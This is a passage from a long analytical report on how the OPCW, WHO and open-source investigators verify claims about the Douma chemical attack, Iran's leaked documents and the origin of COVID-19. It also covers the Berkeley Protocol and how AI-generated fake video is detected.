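| Wilson and Starbird | 913,028 English-language tweets from 218,302 accounts, May 2017 to June 2018 | Critics posted 633,762 tweets from 97,440 accounts; supporters posted 208,265 from 70,670 |
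| Pacheco and colleagues | Over a million English and Arabic tweets from about 42,000 accounts, April 2018 to March 2019 | Several groups that seemed to be coordinating, including dozens of accounts promoting identical "news" sites under different names |
| ISD | About 47,000 tweets from 28 accounts, 2015 to 2021, picked out by keyword | About 19,000 original posts drew 671,000 retweets; 17,000 tweets denied or distorted OPCW findings |

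The critics posted about three times as much as the supporters. It is harder to say how much of this Russia organised. Wilson and Starbird found that Russian state media supplied the critics with footage and interviews, but that many of the critics seemed to be sincere activists. They did not judge whether individual posts were true. Pacheco and colleagues warned that their method could not distinguish malicious from harmless coordination, and that people using a news site's share button could look like a coordinated group.

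ISD found that three Russian government accounts produced 5% of the disinformation it collected but 13% of the retweets around the time of the Douma attack. ISD chose its 28 accounts because they were known for spreading disinformation, so its figures do not show what share of the whole discussion those accounts produced.

None of the four measured what people believed. The 56 million figure is an estimate of how many people the tweets reached, which is weak evidence of how many read them or agreed with them. ISD came closest to measuring an effect when it conducted 16 interviews with Western policymakers and people whom the campaigns had targeted. The policymakers said they had avoided basing decisions on unverified claims, but that dealing with such claims took time and created an atmosphere of doubt. One former American official thought the claims had encouraged a "culture of risk aversion".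 People are not always good judges of what influenced them, but these accounts suggest that disinformation did more to delay policy than to reverse it.

### Iran's leaked documents

In June 2025 Iran said that its agents had obtained a secret archive of Israeli documents. On June 10 the news agency Fars, quoted by TASS, cited an Iranian intelligence source who said the archive showed that the IAEA had given Israel Tehran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iranian media published the first documents on June 12, the day the Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations. According to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025), these outlets said the papers showed Grossi's "full cooperation" with Israel.

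The papers Iran published did not support its allegation of collusion between the IAEA and Israel. The first was a request from Israel, a member of the agency, for a meeting with Grossi, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025). Another appeared to be a planning memo for a university panel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The Jerusalem Post found that some were publicly available records of Grossi's visits. These outlets are Israeli, but anyone can check their descriptions against the published papers. Iran may still have obtained genuine material, since Grossi said that what it had described seemed to concern Israel's Soreq research centre, which the agency monitors.

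The Jerusalem Post reported that after the June bombing, Grossi repeatedly called the accusation that his agency had helped Israel choose its targets "lies" and pointed out that the sites were well known. That is a good answer about the buildings but not about the scientists, though some of their names were public too. The Security Council had put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of them, on a sanctions list in 2007, thirteen years before his assassination. This doesn't prove that no one at the agency ever leaked a name, but Iran has not published evidence that anyone did.

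Iran released more material later in 2025, including personal photographs of Grossi, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*. Publishing such photographs lets an official know that someone has been watching him, but the photographs are not evidence of collusion.

AI-generated videos also spread widely during the June 2025 war. BBC Verify found that the three most popular fakes had more than 100 million views between them. They were about the fighting, not the inspectors. The best-documented deceptions against inspectors have used simpler methods. In April 2018, for example, Russian state television presented stills from a feature film as proof that the White Helmets staged atrocities. Chemical traces in soil are much harder to fake than video. But convincing fakes will make it easier to spread false material in bulk, and they also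 make it easier to dismiss real footage, as Russia's envoy to the OPCW did in 2026 with the Telegram video of a tear-gas grenade falling on a Ukrainian post.

### Honest dissent and organised deception

Ian Henderson, the OPCW inspector who disputed the Douma findings, signed his assessment and set out his calculations, so the Identification Team could find the assumption about height that undermined them. The supposed activists who published the anti-doping files hid their identities and changed some of the documents. Whether a claim is true does not show whether the critic is honest, because an honest critic can be wrong and a dishonest one can quote a genuine document. Better signs of honesty are openness about where the material came from and a claim specific enough to test.

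Honest dissenters are very useful to governments that want to discredit an inquiry. After a few retellings, an inspector's doubt about how an edited draft described some chlorine compounds is treated as proof that rescuers murdered 43 people for a film. According to The Syria Campaign's *Deadly Disinformation*, one of the most widely shared Facebook posts about Syria was by the musician Roger Waters, who wrote that the White Helmets had "probably murdered 34 women and children" to dress the scene. Neither dissenting inspector had said anything like that. Russia also gave Henderson a platform at the United Nations, which made his argument look like part of Russia's case even though it did not depend on Russia.

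Real disinformation can make it too easy to dismiss dissent. ISD acknowledged that its keywords would catch some posts that contained no disinformation, and these could well include accurate quotations from Henderson's assessment. Open criticism from a government is not deception just because it is hostile. Dawn reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister complained in 2026 that Grossi was "entirely at the disposal" of the West and had never condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. He made the charge under his own name, and anyone could compare it with Grossi's public statements.

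### What the bodies changed

The OPCW (2018) said in October 2018 that it had seen more hostile cyber activity since the start of the year. It said it had told its members and taken measures against the activity, but did not describe them. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on the four officers, and in 2021 it agreed to help pay for better cyber security at the OPCW. WHO moved the systems affected by the 2020 leak to a more secure login and trained its staff to recognise attacks.

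The bodies have also become more willing to answer accusations. In April 2018 Üzümcü told the Executive Council that his staff would not respond publicly to governments' statements, even critical ones, and would use meetings with member states instead. This kept the OPCW out of day-to-day disputes, but it meant that the public often heard only the accusation. The Identification Team devoted much of its 2023 Douma report to testing claims that the attack was staged, and in 2025 Grossi rebutted Iran's claims at a press conference.

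Protecting witnesses has proved harder. When the Douma report came out, the White Helmets (2023) asked for international guarantees of safety for first responders and others who had helped investigators. The OPCW can keep a doctor's name out of its reports, but this does little to protect the doctor if the government already knows who was on duty that night.

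## The World Health Organization: outbreak reports and the origin of COVID-19

Most of the claims that WHO checks involve no accusation. Someone reports an unexplained fever, WHO asks the government about it, and the government usually answers because it may need help and could not hide a spreading disease for long. WHO's inquiry into the Wuhan outbreak began this way, but it became an inquiry into whether Chinese officials or scientists were to blame for a pandemic that killed at least 20 million people by WHO's estimate. Nearly seven years later, WHO has still not determined how the pandemic started.

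### How WHO verifies an outbreak

The procedure comes from WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which bind nearly every country. A government must tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory could become an international emergency. WHO also monitors news sites, social media and messages from doctors for signs of outbreaks. In January 2019 the World Economic Forum reported that WHO was picking up about 7,000 signals of possible outbreaks a month, which led to some 300 follow-ups, 30 investigations and 10 full risk assessments.

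If an unofficial report suggests a possible international emergency, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever public-health information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the danger, on site if necessary. If the government declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows. It can also inform the public about an event that is already in the news if people need an independent account.

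Until recently, WHO was only permitted to tell other governments after a refusal. Amendments that took effect on September 19, 2025 changed "may" to "should." Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments, though seven of them said they only needed their parliaments' approval first.

The Regulations define "verification" as the state giving WHO information that confirms the status of an event. WHO mostly verifies an outbreak by asking the government, whereas the IAEA measures the uranium a state has declared.

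Asking a government to confirm an outbreak works better than it sounds. On January 10, 2025, WHO heard of suspected cases of Marburg disease, a relative of Ebola, in north-western Tanzania. It told other governments on January 13 and the public a day later. Tanzania's health minister replied that the samples had tested negative. Less than a week after that denial, on January 20, the country's president confirmed a case, with WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, beside her. The outbreak ended in March after ten deaths.

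The Director-General can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. He first consults the affected government, but he can go ahead if they still disagree after 48 hours. He must also hear a committee of outside experts, whose advice does not bind him. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it. The 2025 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) analysed 101 of the committees' statements and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria and clearer communication.

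### Wuhan, December 31, 2019, to January 30, 2020

| Date | What China disclosed or did | What WHO did or said |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | Wuhan's health commission posts a notice about "viral pneumonia" | Its Beijing office finds the notice |
| January 1 | Wuhan closes the Huanan seafood market | Asks China for information |
| January 2 | | Repeats the request and offers help |
| January 3 | Reports 44 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause | |
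| January 4 | | Mentions the cluster on Twitter |
| January 5 | | Alerts all governments and publishes its first notice, which relays China's finding of no significant spread between people |
| January 9 | Announces a new coronavirus | Calls the quick identification "a notable achievement" |
| January 11 | Scientists publish the first full genome; Wuhan reports a death | |
| January 13 | | Reports Thailand's first case, the first outside China |
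| January 14 | | An official says limited spread between people is possible; WHO's Twitter account relays China's finding of "no clear evidence" of it |
| January 20 | Confirms spread between people | Staff begin a two-day visit to Wuhan |
| January 22–23 | Locks down Wuhan | The expert committee splits, and Tedros does not declare an emergency |
| January 28 | President Xi Jinping receives Tedros in Beijing | Agrees with China on sending international experts |
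| January 30 | | Tedros declares an emergency |

China had a duty to report the outbreak, so how WHO first heard of it matters. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), its office in China "was informed" of the cases on December 31. But WHO's more detailed timeline from June 2020 shows its staff found the notice on the Wuhan commission's website. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, also emailed WHO that day to ask about the cases and mentioned that doctors had isolated the patients. Taiwan later called this a warning that the disease was spreading between people, though the email did not say so directly.

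The Regulations gave China 24 hours to answer WHO's request, but it took about two days. That delay did little harm compared with what China left out. The Associated Press obtained recordings of WHO's internal meetings and found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public. China took even longer to hand over detailed data on patients. In one meeting WHO's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, complained of "very minimal information". Another official said that China was giving WHO news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

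In public, however, Tedros praised China, saying on January 30 that it was "setting a new standard for outbreak response". His defenders argue that WHO had no way to compel China and had to keep its officials talking. The approach brought some access, since a joint mission of 25 experts toured several Chinese cities in February. But other governments were relying on WHO to tell them how much it knew. WHO could have thanked China for its cooperation and still said that it lacked the patient data needed to judge how easily the virus spread.

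The WHO's tweet of January 14, 2020 was a particularly poor choice. It correctly attributed the finding of "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission to China. But the finding meant little, because China's early case definition covered mainly people with serious pneumonia, so its doctors were likely to miss milder infections passing between people.

WHO can inform other governments when a country refuses to cooperate, but this power did not help either, because China never refused outright. It kept answering WHO's questions but shared only part of what it knew, and the Regulations have few provisions for partial answers.

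An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, judged in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on January 22, 2020, eight days before it did. Eight days mattered in a fast-growing epidemic, but it is less clear how much an earlier declaration would have changed, since many governments did little in the month after January 30.

### The joint study of 2021

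In May 2020 WHO's member states asked it to look for the source of the virus. WHO and China agreed on the terms of reference in July, and the international experts arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first cases. The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts, who had to agree on a single report. One of the international members, Peter Daszak, ran an American organisation that had funded bat-virus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory many suspected of a leak.

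Chinese researchers had already done most of the work that the team reviewed. They had searched 76,253 medical records for signs of earlier infections and found no unusual cluster. But they had looked for patients with particular lung changes, so they would have missed milder cases. The international members asked for the raw, anonymised records of 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told Reuters that China provided only a summary.

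In its March 30, 2021 report, the team rated four routes by which the virus might have reached people. It called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct spread from a bat or other original host "possible to likely", frozen food "possible" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The last rating had a weak basis. Team members had visited the Wuhan Institute and heard assurances from its staff, but they had not inspected its laboratories or seen its health and safety records.

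Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory. He said they accepted one on condition that the report did not recommend further study of that route. If his account is accurate, the rating was partly negotiated.

Tedros distanced himself from the report's laboratory assessment on the day it came out. He said that the assessment had not been extensive enough, that the experts had described trouble getting raw data, and that every hypothesis remained open. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, issued a joint statement with similar complaints. Tedros was right, but WHO had agreed to the terms under which the team worked, and the phrase "extremely unlikely" had been in the news since the team's February press conference.

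In July 2021, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus proposed a second round of studies, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan and said it showed "arrogance toward science". No international team has investigated the origin in China since.

### The expert group and what it never received

Tedros then set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), made up of 27 experts from 27 countries who served in a personal capacity. They met 52 times, according to WHO (2025), but had no power to enter any site. They read published studies, listened to presentations and asked governments for data.

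China did not supply the three things SAGO most wanted: more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them, and staff health and safety records from the city's laboratories. Chinese scientists did give presentations to SAGO. In January 2022 they reported testing 32,479 animal samples from 18 provinces without finding the virus, but they did not explain how they had tested the animals or where the farms were.

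China's accusers were not much more helpful. SAGO asked the United States for the data behind its intelligence assessments but did not get them, and Germany replied that its report was not finished. SAGO therefore saw no original raw data from anyone.

An independent check could settle a question when governments and researchers cooperated. Studies in Italy and France had reported signs of infection in stored samples from the autumn of 2019, which suggested the virus might have been spreading in Europe before the Wuhan outbreak. WHO arranged for a laboratory in Rotterdam to retest the remaining samples, but the laboratory could not confirm the results.

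SAGO published its report on June 27, 2025. Its members concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but they could not say when or where. They found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, and none for the frozen-food theory. They could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because they had not seen the records.

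The group disagreed even over this cautious text. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, as did a fourth member, Carlos Morel, who resigned two weeks before publication. María Guzmán of Cuba remained an author but recorded in a footnote that she opposed evaluating a laboratory incident at all. Publishing that disagreement was better practice than the OPCW's handling of dissent over Douma.

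IPS (2025) quoted a critic who said the report added "almost nothing" to what independent investigators had already found. The criticism is fair with regard to new evidence, but SAGO could hardly discover much without access. In *COVID's origins*, a later comment in Nature, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members stood by their conclusion that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

Tedros introduced the report by saying that all hypotheses "must remain on the table". SAGO had not been able to rule any of them out, but his statement made them sound more equally supported than SAGO had found them to be.

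### The market and the laboratory

The case for an animal origin centres on the Huanan market, where traders sold live wild animals that can catch the virus. About a third of the 174 known cases from December 2019 had a link to the market, and many of the other patients lived nearby. Chinese investigators took 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment there, and 73 contained the virus. Some of the positive samples came from stalls that also had genetic traces of raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and palm civets. Samples from the market contained two early lineages, and some researchers infer from their genetics that the virus jumped to people at least twice.

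None of this shows that an animal at the market had the virus. An infected person could have brought it in, and doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. Every sample from 457 animals in and around the market tested negative, but the animals sampled included few of the species most likely to carry the virus, and many other animals had probably gone by the time the market closed. After a second SARS outbreak in 2003, Chinese investigators tested 18 animals at a market in Guangdong before destroying them, and 14 were positive. Nobody has found infected market animals in Wuhan. The closest known relative of the virus, from a bat in Laos, matches only 96.8% of its genome and is too distant to be its direct source.

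The case for a laboratory origin starts from the coincidence that the pandemic began in a city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. In May 2020 analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, judged that the Wuhan Institute met four conditions for the accidental release of a modified virus: a closely related virus, the tools to alter it, experiments with the human receptor it attaches to, and safety failures. Supporters also point to the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells. Scientists had previously inserted such sites into other coronaviruses, but they also occur naturally in some, and no one has produced evidence that the Institute had the virus before the outbreak.

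The laboratory had the conditions for an accident and the market had the conditions for a natural outbreak, but neither fact shows how the pandemic began. The published evidence favours the market because it includes traces of the virus where the suspected animals were on sale, and nothing comparable exists for the laboratory. However, investigators have studied samples from the market but have never searched the laboratory, so the lack of evidence from the laboratory is a weaker reason to doubt an accident than it would be after a proper inspection.

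China's secrecy about the laboratory records is not clear evidence of a leak, because China has also withheld information about the market, where selling wild animals is now illegal, and either origin would embarrass it. In an official paper in April 2025, the Chinese government said that its part of the search for the origin was complete, blamed frozen goods from abroad, and suggested investigating laboratories in other countries.

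### What the intelligence agencies concluded

| Body | Most likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA | Undecided in 2023; laboratory since January 2025 | Low |
| Germany's foreign intelligence service | Laboratory incident | 80–95% likely, according to press reports in 2025 |

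An agency that reports "low confidence" is warning that its information is thin, fragmentary or hard to interpret. Counting the agencies' conclusions as separate votes is a mistake, because the agencies share much of the same material. In 2023 all the American agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and almost all agreed that it was not genetically engineered.

American leaders have been much less careful than their analysts. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the pandemic's true origin. In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released almost 400 pages of records under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, of manipulating intelligence assessments.

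The Livermore assessment was among those records. Its analysts gave "equal weight" to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that has sued for records on a possible leak. The group also judged that Gabbard's press release went further than the documents. A CIA officer, James Erdman, had told the Senate in May that managers altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a leak, though he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA called his testimony "dishonest political theater".

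Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reported on November 23 that a retired CIA officer disputed the government's claim that it could not release more records on the origin of COVID-19. The officer said the intelligence reports remained readable with the secret details removed. If he is right, the United States could publish some of the evidence that SAGO asked for.

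### Why the origin was harder to check, and what it cost WHO

An outbreak keeps producing evidence, so China could limit what it told WHO in January 2020 but could not stop Thailand from testing a sick traveller. The evidence about the origin was mostly in Chinese freezers, farm accounts and laboratory notebooks, and evidence from Thailand could not replace it. A government can also expect medical help if it admits to an outbreak, but demands for compensation if it helps prove its own responsibility for a pandemic.

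The Regulations require a government to share all relevant public-health information about an unusual event, "irrespective of origin or source", which includes accidents. But WHO has no inspectors who can enter a laboratory to check, and the 2025 amendments did not create any.

In 2020, President Trump announced that the United States would leave WHO, accusing it of being under China's control. President Biden reversed the decision. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect on January 22, 2026. His order cited WHO's handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence from member states and what he considered unfairly high American payments. Because he also objected to the payments, it is hard to tell how much the Wuhan dispute mattered, but without it he would have had a much weaker public case. Argentina announced its own withdrawal in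 February 2025, also citing the pandemic.

The United States had been WHO's largest donor. At a meeting in May 2025, the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed, and WHO began cutting staff. At the same meeting, China, which had withheld the records from Wuhan, promised WHO $500 million over five years.

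## Open-source investigators beside the official bodies

China controlled the records that held the evidence about COVID-19's origin, but in a war, people with phones publish some of the evidence, and anyone can study it. Open-source investigation uses only material that the public can see, buy or request. Bellingcat, a group of private investigators, used this method in its *Open Source Survey of Alleged Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018), which relied entirely on videos, satellite images and other people's reports. The survey gave its verdict on April 11, 2018, the day before the first OPCW staff set out for Syria.

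### How analysts located the Douma attack from a desk

The Bellingcat analysts started with two videos of dead bodies, posted in the early hours of April 8. To check that both came from the same building, they looked for details that appeared in each, such as an old woman with one sock pulled down and a child in a red and white striped top. They counted at least 34 bodies.

They then looked for the building. A daylight video of people carrying out the bodies showed the same doorway and a caged window from the street. Two more videos showed Russian military personnel entering the same block, and Russia's defence ministry had announced that its staff had visited Douma. The analysts used these street scenes to work out the building's coordinates, just south-west of a square that local monitoring groups had already named. A sixth video, shot from the roof, showed a yellow cylinder lying in a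 hole in the concrete. When the camera turned, the view matched a satellite image of the neighbourhood.

A video's date is often harder to establish than its location. If the place and date are known, investigators can work out the time of day from the direction of shadows in sunlight. The original file may also contain metadata, such as the camera's clock reading, but social-media sites usually remove it. Investigators couldn't use shadows to time the videos of the bodies, which were filmed indoors at night. However, the first video was posted at 00:20, about five hours after the reported attack, so the people in it had died by then. Because a video may be older than its upload time, investigators also search for earlier copies.

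The roof cylinder was of a type known from earlier chlorine attacks. A second cylinder, which activists had filmed at a place the analysts had not yet identified, also had metal fittings like those on some of the earlier cylinders. Volunteer aircraft spotters had reported two Mi-8 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase and heading towards Douma half an hour before the attack, and two above the city shortly before it. The analysts concluded that a helicopter from Dumayr had "highly likely" dropped a cylinder of what was probably chlorine. Readers could check the roof cylinder's location themselves but had to trust the spotters' reports of the helicopters.

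In June, The New York Times and Forensic Architecture, a London research group that studies buildings as evidence, published a 3D reconstruction. The newspaper could not visit Douma either. Geographical Imaginations' *Scenes of crimes* quotes its explanation that it used pictures "unwittingly provided by the Russian reports". Russian journalists had filmed them to argue that the attack was staged. The researchers digitally reassembled a wrecked metal frame and found that it fitted the roof cylinder. They also matched a grid of marks on the cylinder to metal mesh lying nearby, which suggested that the cylinder had struck the mesh as it fell.

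### What the inspectors added

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission published its final report nearly eleven months after the attack.

| | Bellingcat, April 2018 | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Most likely chlorine, judging by the cylinder | Probably chlorine gas, judging mainly by laboratory samples |
| Deaths | At least 34 bodies, counted on video | 43, according to witnesses |
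| Roof cylinder | Dropped from a helicopter | Damage consistent with a fall |
| Bedroom cylinder | Location still unknown | Visited and measured |
| Responsibility | Helicopter from Dumayr airbase | Outside its mandate |

The OPCW's Identification Team also blamed a helicopter from Dumayr, but not until January 2023. The early verdict was therefore right, although the evidence was thin at the time. Nobody had tested a sample, and doctors were describing symptoms of a nerve agent. The analysts reasoned that a gas cylinder was an unlikely way to deliver sarin, which is a liquid. They did better than the White House, which was still suggesting three days later that sarin might have been used as well.

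The agreement between the private and official investigators is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they shared some evidence. Like the private investigators, the OPCW relied on activists' videos and flight observers. Its samples and measurements were the most independent part of its work. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* presents the inspectors' description of the marks on the roof cylinder as further support for the mesh theory, but the inspectors also wrote that they could not tell whether the mesh was still in place at the time of the attack.

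Laboratories can also detect what cameras can't show. After the chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018, the OPCW identified the same impact points that open-source analysts had already found. But its samples also pointed to sarin or something similar at the site, as Bellingcat's *What the OPCW-FFM Report on the Saraqib Chlorine Attack Tells Us* (2018) acknowledged.

The videos from Douma contained evidence that the inspectors lacked. By the time the inspectors arrived, the bodies were buried and most of the frame from the roof cylinder was gone.

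### Evidence that would otherwise disappear

Social-media companies often delete the videos that investigators need most, because graphic violence breaks their rules. In August 2017 YouTube introduced software to find extremist propaganda, and it also removed thousands of videos documenting atrocities in Syria. Groups such as the Syrian Archive try to copy and catalogue such footage before companies delete it.

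Official teams use some of this material. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Myanmar, whose government refused to admit a UN fact-finding mission. The mission combined online material with first-hand accounts and passed its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. The Gambia relied on the mission's reports when it accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice.

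Information also flows from inspectors to private analysts. After the OPCW published its measurements of the bedroom in Douma, Forensic Architecture corrected the scale of the models in its *Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018) and used them to test a diagram by Ian Henderson, the dissenting inspector. The diagram seemed to show that the cylinder was too big for the hole. But if the hole was drawn at the right size, the cylinder in the diagram was 1.48 metres long, and the OPCW had measured it at 1.40 metres. Henderson had also drawn the frame as it looked after the impact bent it. Forensic Architecture published this reply years before the OPCW gave its own detailed answer.

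### The Berkeley Protocol

The Protocol is voluntary. It sets stricter standards than journalists usually follow, because courts may later examine the material and call the investigator to testify.

An investigator who finds a relevant video should save at least the web address, the page's underlying code and a dated image of the full page, and compute a hash, a short code derived from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. One copy stays untouched while analysts work on others, and a log records everyone who handles it. This digital chain of custody can show that nobody has changed the file since the investigator saved it, but not that the video was genuine.

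To check whether a video is genuine, investigators examine its source, the file and what it shows, and see whether the three are consistent. They should work with several hypotheses, and record their searches because different search engines can give very different results. They should also consider who is missing from the internet. For example, a search about rape in a war will probably turn up much less about men and older women than about young women.

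### The case against the private investigators

Early verdicts can make official inspectors look late, or as if they are confirming what has already been decided. Some early reports are also wrong. After the Douma attack, a Syrian monitoring group reported a separate chlorine attack near a bakery the same afternoon, with 25 casualties, many of them dead. The group's regional manager later admitted to the reporter James Harkin that shelling had caused those deaths, according to The Intercept's *What Happened in Douma?* (2019).

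Harkin visited Douma and concluded that a Syrian army helicopter had carried out the attack, but he criticized the footage. The activists who shot it sided with the rebels, and rescuers' cameras recorded only what the armed groups allowed. Eyal Weizman, who runs Forensic Architecture, told Harkin he was "close to certain" that someone had moved both cylinders before they were photographed. A former OPCW official suspected that activists had planted the cylinders, though he still thought Syrian aircraft might have attacked with some other poison.

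Funding gives critics another reason for suspicion. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, supported the Bellingcat survey, and Bellingcat has also accepted grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. The British-led company that trained and equipped the White Helmets received American and British government money and had paid Syrian activists to make films against Assad. This is a good reason to want someone else to check the analysis, though it doesn't show that any particular video is false.

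Private investigators also have no duty to hear the accused. The OPCW had to receive and answer Syria's objections, whereas the April 2018 survey did not discuss whether someone might have staged the scene. Bellingcat, which published the survey, discussed that possibility at length only later, in *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 3* (2020). The Berkeley Protocol's advice to consider several hypotheses would help. But the Protocol's definition of open-source work excludes questioning people, so an investigator could follow that definition and never contact the accused.

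Rival analysts reached the opposite conclusion from the same pictures. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW*, by academic critics, treats the position of the corpses as a sign that the victims had died elsewhere. Russia's military television channel cut between the two buildings, making it look as if a man was feeding chickens beside the cylinder said to have killed dozens of people. The chickens lived in the other building, in the flat with the other cylinder, where nobody had died.

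Defenders of open-source investigation usually argue that anyone can repeat the work. The British broadcaster Channel 4 pointed out that the tools for locating the Douma videos were available to everyone, and Forensic Architecture put its models online for others to download. Forensic Architecture also conceded that the hole in the bedroom ceiling and the cylinder's position on the bed "do not easily align", which helped its critics.

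This is a good answer to the charge of bias in the analysis. The chicken footage, for example, misleads only viewers who don't check where each shot was filmed. The same answer is weaker against doubts about the footage itself, because a hundred people can locate a video correctly without learning what happened before filming began. Agreement between opponents is more persuasive. Theodore Postol, who had disputed the standard accounts of earlier sarin attacks, watched the Douma footage and agreed with Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, that both cylinders had fallen from the air.

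### Generated video

The cover of the Berkeley Protocol is a fake satellite image made with AI. By 2026, Russian units were publishing AI-generated videos that showed them capturing Ukrainian towns they did not hold, according to a Financial Times investigation described in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Bern's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) had reported the same practice two months earlier for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The institute maps the front line partly from soldiers' videos, so such fakes could distort its maps.

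Software is poor at detecting AI-generated videos of emergencies. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the opening frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and the generators produced 16,056 fakes. Seven standard detectors had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests, where 50% is no better than guessing, but their averages on the new clips were between 44% and 57%.

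Detection got worse when the researchers imitated reposting by compressing and shrinking the clips, lowering the frame rate and adding a news logo. The share of fakes caught by AI models trained for the task fell from 46% to 1.4%. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), which used 10,000 videos with similar compression, also found that most detectors based on general vision-and-language models missed most fakes. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test on political deepfakes from social media, paid tools did better than free ones but still struggled.

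People did somewhat better than the standard detectors. Twenty reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues recognised about 60% of the fakes, but also called 23% of the real clips fake. If half the clips in a collection were fake, a reviewer with those rates who called a clip fake would be right about 73% of the time. But the reviewers saw each clip without context, and an investigator can look for other footage of the same event.

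Generated videos that use a real photograph as their opening frame are a particular problem for open-source work. Given a photograph of a street, a generator can keep the real buildings and add an explosion. An analyst would then locate the video correctly and could wrongly take this as evidence that the explosion happened. Footage of the same event from different angles, filmed by unconnected people, is much harder to fake consistently. The Douma survey had several such videos, including some of the Russian visit.

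Investigators do catch some fakes. On November 15, 2026, a Russian military blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in the Ukrainian city of Druzhkivka. The Institute for the Study of War judged that someone had altered it with AI (Katola, 2026, *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*). Two days later, a video appeared to show damage to the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories ran it through two online detectors. Both found signs of AI, and one identified Google's software as the generator. These cases are little help in estimating how many fakes succeed, because fact-checkers never list a fake that fools everyone.

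Unreliable detectors also make it easier to dismiss real pictures. In October 2023, Israel published a photograph of a burned child after the Hamas attack, and a free online tool labelled it AI-generated. People shared the result as proof of a hoax, though the digital-forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign that AI had made the picture. An inspector who has physical samples can use them to answer such a charge, but an open-source group may have only the picture.

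## Consent, delay and the loss of evidence across the cases

Inspectors can collect physical samples only if someone lets them in while the evidence still exists. Treaties give them several ways to gain access, some of which look very strong on paper, but inspectors have mostly entered by agreement. Governments have hardly ever used the strongest treaty powers.

### The legal routes to a site

An invitation is usually the fastest route to an inspection, because the government already wants the visit. Ukraine invited inspectors in 2022, as Romania had in 1992. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), Romania's new government told the IAEA that the previous one had secretly experimented with reprocessing nuclear fuel, a way of extracting plutonium, and asked the agency to check.

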